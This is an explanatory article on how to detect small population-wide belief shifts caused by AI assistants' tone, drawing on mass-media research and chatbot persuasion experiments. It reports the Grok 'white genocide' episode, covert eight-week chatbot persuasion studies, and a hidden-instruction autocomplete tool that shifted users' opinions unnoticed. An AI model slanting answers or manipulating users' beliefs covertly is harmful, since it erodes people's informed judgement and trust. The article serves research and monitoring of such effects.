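# Detecting population-wide belief shifts caused by the tone of AI assistants

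## What a diffuse belief shift is and why one conversation cannot show it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now answer questions for a large part of the public. When an assistant answers a contested question, it has to choose what to put first, what to stress and what to leave out. *Assistant tone* is the usual way an assistant makes these choices, and how confident or warm it usually sounds. It does not include open advocacy, where an assistant plainly argues for a position. A *slant* is a consistent tilt in tone towards one side of a question, visible only across many answers. A *diffuse belief shift* is a change in the average or spread of beliefs in a population, made up of individual changes too small to notice one by one. The worry is that a slant in a widely used assistant could cause such a shift while every single conversation looked normal.

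The political episode that most people associate with chatbots, which looked nothing like a diffuse belief shift, began on 14 May 2025. That day Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started adding remarks about a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In one case described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast's account asked for a shortstop's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then went into a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The remarks continued for a few hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. SpaceDaily reported that the company promised to publish its system prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring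 team.

Anyone who read one of those replies could see that something had gone wrong. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) contrasts the episode with a less obvious possibility, that a chatbot could change its users' views without their noticing by emphasizing some sources or arguments over others. For example, an assistant might answer questions about rent control accurately and politely, and give the arguments on both sides, but open with the arguments in favour slightly more often than with those against. No single reply would contain anything that a user would object to or post a screenshot of.

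### A tilt of two percentage points

Suppose that this assistant used to open with the case for rent control in 50% of its answers and that after an update it does so in 52%. A user asks once and gets an answer that opens with the case for. The weight of that answer as evidence is the ratio of two probabilities, the chance of seeing it from a slanted assistant and the chance of seeing it from an even one:

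0.52 / 0.50 = 1.04

By Bayes' rule, the user should multiply the odds that the assistant is slanted by this ratio. A user who thought there was a 50% chance of slant moves to 51%. An answer that opens with the case against multiplies the odds by 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, which brings the user back to about 50%. The Grok replies were much stronger evidence. If an unaltered chatbot would bring up South African farmers in one baseball answer in a million, and an altered one in one in ten, a single such reply multiplies the odds by 100,000.

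More answers help the user only slowly, because the two kinds nearly cancel out. If the assistant is slanted, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by 0.52 × ln 1.04 + 0.48 × ln 0.96, or about 0.0008 per answer. The user would need around 3,700 answers to get from even odds to 20 to 1. At ten such questions a week, this would take about seven years, and the user would have to keep a tally.

A researcher who wants to compare the assistant before and after the update has to estimate both rates, which takes more answers still. The usual formula for the number needed from each version is

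n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.50 and 0.52. The value z₁ = 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The value z₂ = 0.84 belongs to 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real change of this size four times in five. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2500 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

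so the researcher needs about 9,800 answers from the old version and as many from the new. Since the difference enters as a square, a tilt half as large needs four times as many, about 39,000 per version. The same formula, turned around, gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. With 1,000 answers per version it is about 6 percentage points, and an auditor who stopped there would most likely miss the two-point tilt and report no change.

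These numbers are somewhat optimistic. It is easy to record which argument comes first, but a human or another model has to judge whether an answer sounds too sure or omits something important, and both make mistakes. If they mislabel one answer in ten at random, the measured difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and the number of answers needed per version rises to about 15,300. The formula also treats the answers as independent draws, but thousands of answers to one question about rent control are weak evidence of the assistant's tone on immigration.

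Still, anyone who can query an assistant with a program can easily collect 9,800 answers, and the company that runs it can do so even more easily. A single conversation has too few answers to show the shift, and a single user will never see enough.

### From what the assistant says to what people believe

A tilt in an assistant's answers does not show that its users' beliefs have shifted. Researchers need separate measurements of what the assistant says, what users are exposed to, and what they come to believe. They can study the answers by putting questions to the assistant. *Exposure*, how often a person encounters the content in question, depends on what people ask, which version and settings they have, and how much of each answer they read. To learn what people believe, researchers have to ask them.

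An assistant's slant, its users' exposure to that slant, and their opinions can each change without the others. An assistant may have a strong slant on a tariff that hardly anyone asks about. Its users may read slanted answers every week and keep the same opinions, because their minds were made up or because they had already heard the same views on television. And opinion may change because of a recession or a war while the assistant's tone stays constant. So neither evidence of slant nor a change in users' opinions is enough to show that the assistant influenced them.

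Exposure is the hardest of the three to reconstruct afterwards. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that assistants give different answers to different people and at different times, and that most of these answers leave no public trace. If nobody asked an assistant a particular question last year and saved the reply, researchers cannot now find out what the reply would have been. Someone who suspects that an assistant caused a change in opinion may therefore have no record of its answers to examine.

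A simple identity ties the quantities together:

population shift = share of people who use the assistant × share of users exposed × average effect per exposed user

Researchers usually express the effect in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary within a group, so that studies with different questions and scales can be compared. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one SD is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 SD is a change of 5 points.

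The identity is exact for the average as long as the assistant has no effect on people who do not meet the slanted content. That condition is doubtful, because users talk to non-users, and a journalist who drafts with an assistant may pass its emphasis on to readers who have never used one. The identity also doesn't measure the spread of opinion. An assistant that drew people on both sides towards the middle could narrow the spread, and one that reinforced what all its users already thought could widen it. Either change could leave the average where it was, so anyone tracking only averages would miss it.

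### How many people use assistants, and for what

The share of people who use an assistant is the best documented of the three factors. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly active users. The company has since raised the figure to 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that one person with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can be counted more than once. If one in a hundred of a billion users asked one question a week about a disputed policy, even a two-point tilt would change the opening of 200,000 answers every week.

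*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter did so daily. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. A later Pew survey, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), found that 77% came across such summaries at least sometimes. So people who avoid chatbots can still read a good deal of text written by a model.

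Far fewer people go to chatbots for news. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of American adults did. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries surveyed do so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, which uses the same data, reports no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the American share in Pew's surveys has risen since. Pew and the Reuters Institute ask different questions at different times of year, which may fully explain the disagreement.

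On politics the answer depends heavily on the wording:

- Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for that purpose in October, shortly before the midterm elections.
- In a poll that Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes, 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter.
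- Metaxa and Engler cite a poll from March 2026 in which 39% of Americans had used AI to understand politics at least rarely.
- In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves some 44% who at least did not say never.

Some of these questions concern one election and others concern politics in general, and "at least rarely" includes people who asked just once.

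The population shift given by the identity depends heavily on who counts as exposed. This illustration assumes an effect of 0.1 SD per exposed user, which is probably generous, since Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly against its users' views for eight weeks and got an average effect of 0.034 SD. If the people exposed are the 8% of adults who asked about the election, the population moves by 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 SD, or 0.4 percentage points on an evenly divided question. If they are the 44%, it moves by 0.044 SD, or 2.2 points, although 0.1 SD is hard to believe for the many in that group who would have seen very little of the content. Verasight's poll, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, could not reliably detect either shift, even though 0.4 points in an electorate of 150 million is 600,000 people.

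### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Differences in opinion between people who use assistants and people who do not may not come from the assistants, because the two groups already differed beforehand (*selection*). Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of American adults under 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of those aged 50 and over. In the Reuters Institute's data, 18% of the keenest news consumers got news from chatbots, against 7% of people who followed the news once a day. The figure was 16% for people on the far left and 15% for those on the far right, compared with 10% overall. The institute attributes this to people at the political extremes tending to be more interested in news. A researcher who compared chatbot news users with everyone else would therefore probably find the users further from the political centre, even if no chatbot had ever changed a mind.

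Trust raises the same problem. The Reuters Institute reports that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, while 17% of non-users trust such news. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can do so with *random assignment*, in which the equivalent of a coin toss decides who gets which version of an assistant. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap larger than chance would produce must come from the version.

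### A shift is not in itself a harm

People consult assistants partly to change their minds. If most of a population had a badly wrong idea of how much its government spends on foreign aid, and assistants brought them closer to the true figure, that would count as a diffuse belief shift, and a welcome one. Metaxa and Engler, who want assistants closely monitored, say that persuasiveness is "not inherently good or bad" and that its net effect depends on how the information compares with what people would otherwise have read. They cite an experiment in which people who researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with a language model gained as much political knowledge as people who used Google Search. They also mention research suggesting that what people learn from a model's summaries may be shallower. Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they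 run into inaccuracies at least sometimes.

For the same reason, the 50% in the rent control example is a point of reference and not a standard of fairness. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, an assistant that opened with each side equally often might mislead people more than one that opened with the favoured side more often. A researcher who has established that tone changed and that opinion followed can then check factual beliefs against the facts. But a question like how much weight tenants' interests should have against landlords' has no correct answer to check against, and people will disagree about whether the shift was an improvement.

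## Lessons from agenda-setting and cultivation research on mass media

Researchers who studied newspapers and television were looking for influence that reached millions of people but changed each of them only slightly, decades before AI assistants existed. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder recount in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982) that American social scientists who set out to study propaganda in the 1940s found that it mostly reinforced what people already thought. Two research traditions that began in the late 1960s looked for subtler effects. *Agenda-setting* research asks whether the attention the media give to an issue affects how important the public thinks it is. *Cultivation* research asks whether years of watching television make people's beliefs about the world more like what television shows. Both compare a record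 of what the media carried with surveys of what people believed, and a study of AI assistants would have to do much the same.

### The Chapel Hill study

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about what they saw as the key issues. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town, and recorded how much emphasis each issue got. The five main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. In 1972, McCombs and Shaw reported a correlation of 0.967 between the emphasis in the media and the voters' judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

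Later studies often compare the two rankings directly, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's rank in the media and its rank among the public. Two rankings of five issues that differ only by a swap of neighbours have a correlation of 0.9. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of these give 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce such close agreement about 4% of the time. Researchers have since found correlations of 0.5 or higher in most comparisons.

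The Chapel Hill design didn't need voters who had avoided the news, because it compared issues rather than people. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. It would be the same whether the leading issue worried 90% of voters or 25%.

### Whether the media lead or follow

A high correlation could also arise because editors covered what their readers already worried about, or because events drove both. A war, for example, gets into the newspapers and alarms people directly. Longer records help a little. Over the 1960s as a whole, the pattern of coverage in news magazines had a correlation of 0.78 with the problems Americans named as most important in Gallup polls. Iyengar and colleagues think comparisons over time suit the theory better than a single snapshot, because issues come and go. But a riot that made the news in the same month that it made people anxious would also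 produce a good match in timing.

Iyengar and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the news themselves. In November 1980 they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to come to a Yale office on six consecutive days. On the first day the participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On each of the next four they watched an edited recording of network news, believing it was the previous evening's broadcast. One group of 13 people saw inserted stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, and the other 15 people saw nothing about defence. On the sixth day everyone rated the problems again. Defence had risen from sixth place to second in the first group and had not moved in the second.

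In a second experiment, with 44 people, defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw extra stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw extra stories about pollution. Extra stories about inflation had no effect. The researchers attributed this to participants already rating inflation at 18.5 on a 20-point scale before they saw any stories.

The inserted stories also affected how people judged President Carter. In the second experiment, ratings of his record on defence correlated at 0.88 with ratings of his overall performance among people who had seen the defence stories, and at 0.53 among the rest. Iyengar and colleagues use the term *priming* for this effect, in which a problem that gets more attention counts for more when people evaluate a politician. The evidence for priming was less consistent than for agenda-setting, and in the first experiment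 the link between Carter's defence record and his perceived competence was opposite to what priming predicts. If priming is real, an assistant that often brought up housing costs could lead people to judge their mayor mainly by rents, without changing their views of how the mayor had handled them. A survey that asked only about rent policy would miss this.

Nobody in either experiment voiced suspicion about its purpose. Participants who remembered more of the inserted stories were no more likely to have changed their views, so people's reports of what they noticed may be a poor guide to what influenced them. Participants who mentally argued with the stories changed their views less, and they tended to know the most about politics.

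The groups were tiny, though. With 13 and 15 people, and ignoring the help that the first-day answers give, the minimum detectable effect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/13 + 1/15) ≈ 1.06 SD

which is about ten times the 0.1 SD that the rent control illustration already treated as generous. Also, the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a condition, so they had even fewer independent units than participants. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to overstate it. These two are good evidence that coverage can raise an issue's importance, and weak evidence of how much it does so in ordinary life.

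### Randomising the news week by week

Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White spent nearly five years arranging a test with real news and a national audience, which they report in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one of them for publishing the articles. They then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

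King, Schneer and White ran this experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. The articles raised the number of posts by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect fell to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, they produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume. The number of people posting also rose, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the view the articles favoured. The researchers point out that this need not mean that anyone was persuaded, since people who already agreed with the articles may have spoken up.

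The unit of randomisation was the whole country in a given week. This makes the design attractive for studying something that everyone uses, because the same country a week earlier or later serves as the control. But it works only if effects fade quickly. If articles from the first week had still been influencing people in the second, the two weeks would have looked more alike and the estimate would have been too low. For the same reason, comparing neighbouring weeks would largely miss the effect of a slant that changed beliefs slowly and permanently.

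Anand, King and colleagues (2025) later measured individual beliefs in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on four experiments in which about 15,000 readers altogether saw a copy of the site's homepage with either a true story or a false version of it. Among readers who saw the true story that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, 68.5% answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false story that it had risen. Yet the average effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero in all four experiments. For instance, readers of the false crime story felt about as safe walking in their neighbourhood after dark as readers of the true one.

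The readers answered directly after seeing a single story, so this experiment cannot show what years of such stories would do. But it suggests that a survey about the influence of assistants should include factual questions. A survey that asked only for opinions could find no change even if people's beliefs about crime had shifted by 33 percentage points.

### Cultivation and the mean world

George Gerbner and his group at the University of Pennsylvania were interested in effects of television that were too slow to detect in any single week. They thought that television drama told nearly everyone much the same stories, night after night, and that this repetition shaped what viewers took to be normal.

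*Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes a two-step method. First, trained coders watched samples of network drama and recorded, among other things, who committed violence and who suffered it. They counted only clear physical violence or a credible threat of it. By 1979 they had coded 1,674 programmes. Second, the researchers took survey questions to which television and real life suggest different answers, and compared how light and heavy viewers responded. Light viewing commonly meant less than two hours a day, and heavy viewing more than four.

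Heavy television viewers overestimated how common violence was. They were also more likely to fear walking alone at night in their own neighbourhood and to think other people only looked out for themselves. Gerbner's group called this outlook the *mean world syndrome*.

In the 1980 report, the researchers added the idea of *mainstreaming*, after finding that heavy viewers from different social groups resembled each other more than light viewers from the same groups did. For example, non-white respondents were on the whole more mistrustful than white respondents, but heavy viewing was associated with less mistrust among non-white respondents and more among white respondents.

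Mainstreaming can cancel out in an average. Suppose 60% of light viewers in one group distrust strangers, compared with 40% in another group of the same size, while the figure for heavy viewers is 50% in both groups. If viewing is the cause, television has closed a gap of 20 percentage points, but the overall average is 50% for light and heavy viewers alike. Daniel Romer of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, who was invited to comment on an essay marking 50 years of cultivation research, considers mainstreaming one of the theory's most important features. According to the center's *Cumulative Exposure*, he thinks researchers in the field have yet to appreciate it fully.

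### The dispute over controls

Heavy and light television viewers differ in other ways besides how much they watch. A hypothetical city has two districts of equal size. In the dangerous one, 60% of people are heavy viewers, perhaps because they prefer to stay in, and 50% are afraid to walk alone at night. In the safe one, 20% are heavy viewers and 20% are afraid. Viewing has no effect on fear in either district, but across the city 42.5% of heavy viewers are afraid, compared with 30% of light viewers, a correlation of about 0.13 between heavy viewing and fear.

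Critics argued that Gerbner's group had made this kind of mistake. Jamieson and Romer (2014) summarise the main objections in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*. Doob and Macdonald (1979) studied Toronto residents and found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they controlled for neighbourhood crime. Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch separately reanalysed the American surveys that Gerbner's group had used, and each found that the differences between heavy and light viewers disappeared after he controlled for demographic characteristics. People with low incomes or little education watched more television and were more likely to mistrust others, which could explain the original findings without any influence from television.

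Gerbner and his colleagues replied that the critics assumed television affected everyone in the same way. If it made some groups more mistrustful and others less, an average over the whole sample would show little effect. They also relied on the idea of *resonance*, that television has more effect on people whose surroundings resemble what they see on the screen, such as residents of high-crime areas. Hirsch rejected these arguments in *Distinguishing Good Speculation from Bad Theory* (1981).

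The mainstreaming defence is arithmetically sound, since effects in opposite directions can cancel, but mainstreaming and resonance together can explain almost any result. Supporters of cultivation theory can cite mainstreaming when heavy viewers in two groups are more alike than light viewers, and resonance when they are further apart. Survey results can count against the theory only if researchers write down in advance which groups should converge and which should not.

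Gerbner and colleagues also surveyed New Jersey schoolchildren in successive years and reported that heavy viewers became more apprehensive over the following year. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows whether the viewing or the fear came first. Something else about the heavy viewers might still have made them more fearful as they grew older.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

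Decades of further surveys have hardly changed the size of the association. Jamieson and Romer cite a 1990s meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that put the average correlation between watching television and holding beliefs that resemble what it shows at 0.091. A much larger meta-analysis, published in 2021, pooled 3,842 estimates from 406 independent samples and found an average of 0.107. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) found an average of 0.123 for social media across 66 samples.

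A correlation of 0.107 means that differences in viewing account for about 1% of the variation in beliefs (0.107² ≈ 0.011). If viewing and belief both follow a bell curve, about 53% of people who watch more than average hold the television view more strongly than average, compared with about 47% of people who watch less, a difference too small to see in individuals.

It is less clear that television causes the difference. Jamieson and Romer point out that nearly all the studies in the earlier meta-analysis surveyed people only once. Pooling hundreds of studies averages out chance error but not a bias that the studies share, and the imaginary city had a correlation of 0.13 even though television had no effect there. The 2021 meta-analysis found that the association had stayed stable over the decades despite enormous changes in television, and interpreted this as a sign of an enduring relationship.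 A persistent confounder could equally explain the stability, such as people who are poor or unwell spending more time at home.

### When everyone gets the same message

Even if the whole correlation were causal, it would not measure how far television had moved the population. Suppose that each daily hour of viewing moves a belief by b standard deviations. Then

correlation = b × SD of viewing

population shift = b × average viewing

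where the shift, in SD of the belief, is relative to a world without television. If people watch three hours a day on average, with an SD of two hours, a correlation of 0.107 implies that b is about 0.054 and that the shift is 0.16 SD.

Now suppose everyone watches nearly the same amount, so the average is still three hours but the SD is only half an hour. Television still moves the population by 0.16 SD, but the correlation drops to 0.027, and a survey needs about 11,000 people to detect it reliably, up from about 700. If everyone watched exactly three hours, the correlation would vanish and no survey comparing heavy and light viewers could find the effect, however large.

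Cultivation researchers were in a similar situation. Almost every American household had a television, and the content was steady. Gerbner and colleagues' violence index was 174 in 1979, compared with a 13-year average of 178. So the researchers could find neither a normal group of unexposed people nor an unexposed period. Hirsch separated out the few people who watched no television and found that they were more fearful than light viewers. People who avoid something that nearly everyone does are probably unusual in other ways, which makes them a poor comparison group.

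Fox News reached some towns years before others, which left an unexposed group for a while. When a new channel does not spread this way, researchers can compare years instead of people. Jamieson and Romer coded 475 hours of popular prime-time drama from 1972 to 2010 and counted the violent sequences per hour. They compared these rates with 25 Gallup surveys that had asked Americans whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. The audience's mix of incomes and education changes little from one year to the next, so it cannot easily explain a sudden rise in fear. In years when television violence was above its long-run trend, fear was also above its trend, even after allowing for the crime rate.

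Their result differs from what the theory predicts in one respect. Television violence was not related to whether people thought crime in their area had gone up. Focus Online readers showed the opposite pattern, in that their beliefs about crime changed a lot but how safe they felt hardly changed. A single news story is very different from decades of drama, but a researcher who had measured only fear, or only beliefs about crime, would have reached the wrong conclusion in one of the two cases.

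With 25 data points, anything else that happened to rise and fall with television violence could have produced the association. Jamieson and Romer also removed the long-run trend from each series before comparing them, which is standard practice because any two things that drift over decades will correlate even if they are unrelated. But a diffuse belief shift may itself be a slow drift, in which case removing the trend would remove it too.

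The group of people unexposed to AI assistants is already shrinking, since many who avoid chatbots still read AI summaries in search results. Comparing users of two assistants would not reveal the effect of a slant that both assistants share. But a company can give randomly chosen users a different version of its assistant, which a national broadcaster could not easily do with the evening news.

### From broadcasts to private conversations

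The two-step method applies fairly directly to AI assistants. To study the rent control example, researchers would code many of an assistant's answers for which arguments come first, and survey its users on how much weight they give those arguments. They could also compare issues, as the Chapel Hill study did. If an update changes the assistant's tone on rent control but not on school funding, school funding can serve as a comparison even when everyone uses the assistant. In the first New Haven experiment, defence was the only one of eight problems on which the two groups diverged by more than chance would explain, which is much more convincing than a general rise in concern would have been.

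The coding step is harder for assistants than for television, which was public. Every viewer of a channel saw the same broadcast, and Iyengar and colleagues could get old stories from an archive of television news at Vanderbilt University. Outside researchers have no such archive for assistants, and the questions they put to an assistant themselves may differ from the ones real users ask.

Personalisation makes hours of use a poor measure of exposure. Gerbner's group could assume that most people watched whatever was on, so an extra hour of television meant more of the same content. Of two people who each spend an hour a day with an assistant, one may discuss immigration and the other only recipes. The two meta-analyses suggest that such differences in content matter more as people gain control over what they see. Beliefs were more strongly related to total television viewing than to viewing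 of particular genres, although the gap has narrowed over time. For social media, however, Hermann and colleagues found stronger associations with exposure to specific types of content than with general use. A survey about assistants should therefore ask people what they use them for as well as how often.

The biggest difference between assistants and mass media is that users start the conversation. An editor decides whether rent control is in the news, but users usually raise it with an assistant themselves, so the assistant has less power to choose the subject than to choose which aspects of it come first. The old question of whether media lead or follow public opinion therefore also applies to each conversation. Someone who asks why rent control fails will probably get an answer with more arguments against it than someone who asks whether it works. If the first person ends up more opposed,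 the cause could be the assistant's slant or the opinion that led to the question.

Users can also argue with an assistant, and unlike a newscast, it can respond to their objections. In New Haven, people who silently disagreed with the news stories were harder to influence, and Hermann and colleagues found weaker associations in studies that measured active use of social media. Both findings suggest that people might resist an assistant better than they resist television, but the assistant's replies could weaken that resistance.

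## Short experiments on whether ordinary answers move opinions

Researchers can test whether an assistant's replies overcome this resistance by randomly giving people different answers and asking their opinions right afterwards. These experiments estimate the average effect per exposed user, one of the three factors that make up a population shift.

Many short experiments have studied chatbots instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reported one of the largest in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The conversations moved opinion by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale. This is a useful benchmark for open persuasion, but an assistant that only informs or helps people may have a much smaller effect, or none.

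### Default answers

An experiment on history resembles the rent control example. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each participant read either text from Wikipedia or one of three kinds of summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher and gave it no political instructions. For the liberal and conservative summaries, they first gave it a set of political opinions to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate.

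After each text, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers by 0.28 SD compared with Wikipedia, so GPT-4o's default slant had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal one. The conservative summaries moved readers by 0.13 SD in the other direction, mainly among people who were already conservative.

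The default effect is less certain than the liberal one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 478 people, and the minimum detectable effect was

2.8 × √(2/478) ≈ 0.18 SD

An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.14 SD only about 58% of the time, so the estimate may well be too high. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summaries when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Splitting a sample makes small effects much harder to detect, so these subgroup results neither contradict nor support the overall result.

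The experiment also used Wikipedia as its reference point, which may have its own slant. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o framed many similar events in a liberal way, even when it wasn't instructed to write as a historian, but readers saw only two of these events.

People usually ask a chatbot questions instead of reading a finished summary. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* that people who had discussed a policy with a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to take the chatbot's side. Most of the participants' messages were requests for information. In August 2026 the team released a new version of the paper, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, with a new experiment that found no such effect.

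In the new experiment, 1,523 Americans each considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned them either to answer straight away or to spend three minutes with a chatbot first. Some chatbots were told to argue for a side. Others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and the researchers chose these because their answers to survey questions on that topic leaned clearly conservative or liberal. The analysis includes 391 cases in which the participant sent no message and let the timer run out, so it estimates an *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people who never received it.

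Chatbots that behaved naturally moved people's opinions by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Instructing chatbots to argue for a side increased movement towards that side by 10.6 points compared with natural behaviour.

The opinion change measured in the older experiment may have come from reflection rather than persuasion. Participants with a chatbot had to spend at least three minutes on a question and spent a median of 225 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those without one. If thinking longer about a policy happens to move people in the direction the model leans, this comparison wrongly attributes that change to the model. The new experiment compared people who had talked to a conservative-leaning model with people who had talked to a liberal-leaning one, so both groups had spent the same time.

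The new result rules out only fairly large effects. Aldahoul and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.82 to 1.17, where 1 means no effect. Judging by how their other odds ratios convert into percentage points, that is about −1.8 to +1.4 points. The smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful was about 4 points on the same conversion, and they stopped recruiting early because they had almost no chance of finding one that big. But a one-point effect would fit their data, and that is larger than the 0.4-point population shift in the election illustration.

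It is also unclear how slanted the participants' conversations were. Conversations with the steered chatbots ended on the assigned side 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the natural ones, which is about what chance would produce if every conversation ended on one side or the other. A model that picks the conservative option in a survey may still give a balanced account when asked about taxes. If so, the experiment shows that a model's survey answers poorly predict its influence, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a slanted conversation.

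This could also explain why the history summaries had an effect and the natural conversations did not. Another possible reason is that most Americans have heard many arguments about gun control but few about the Seattle General Strike, so a summary of the strike makes up more of what they know about it. A diffuse shift may therefore be more likely on obscure subjects than on the controversies pollsters usually ask about.

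### Confidence and detail

Assistant tone also includes how sure an answer sounds and how much evidence it offers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied both qualities by asking 304 Americans to judge 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion. Participants rated each one on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%, then read an AI response and could move the slider again. Some responses contained more facts, statistics and citations than others. The researchers also varied how confident the responses sounded, from words like "might" and "possibly" to words like "clearly" and "proven".

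Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. After highly confident responses, participants also moved the slider towards the AI's position, but fewer crossed the midpoint and changed sides. Participants sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it, and this happened more when the AI sounded unsure.

Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether people supported or opposed each proposal, so they would have missed anyone who still supported a proposal but less strongly, such as someone whose support fell from 90% to 60%. A survey on rent control should therefore also ask how strongly people hold their view.

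Wu and colleagues probably got larger changes than ordinary use would produce, because they asked people to reconsider after each response. Still, their result suggests that an update could increase an assistant's influence without giving it any slant. If all its answers became more detailed, users' opinions might move closer to what it told them on each subject. Since some answers would favour the left and others the right, a survey that combined many subjects into a single political score could show no change.

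### Suggestions that people write into their own text

Assistants also help people write, and users may adopt the assistant's words as their own. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else had an autocomplete tool, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the tool favour social media for about half of these people and oppose it for the rest.

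In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable tool said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable tool moved opinion by 0.22 SD, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Convenience doesn't fully explain these shifts, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the tool and took only 11.5% whole from it.

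Few participants noticed the slant. Among people whose view the tool supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. Only about 20% of the people whose view it opposed thought the tool had influenced their argument. Asking users whether an assistant is biased would therefore be a poor way to detect a slant, especially one toward their own views.

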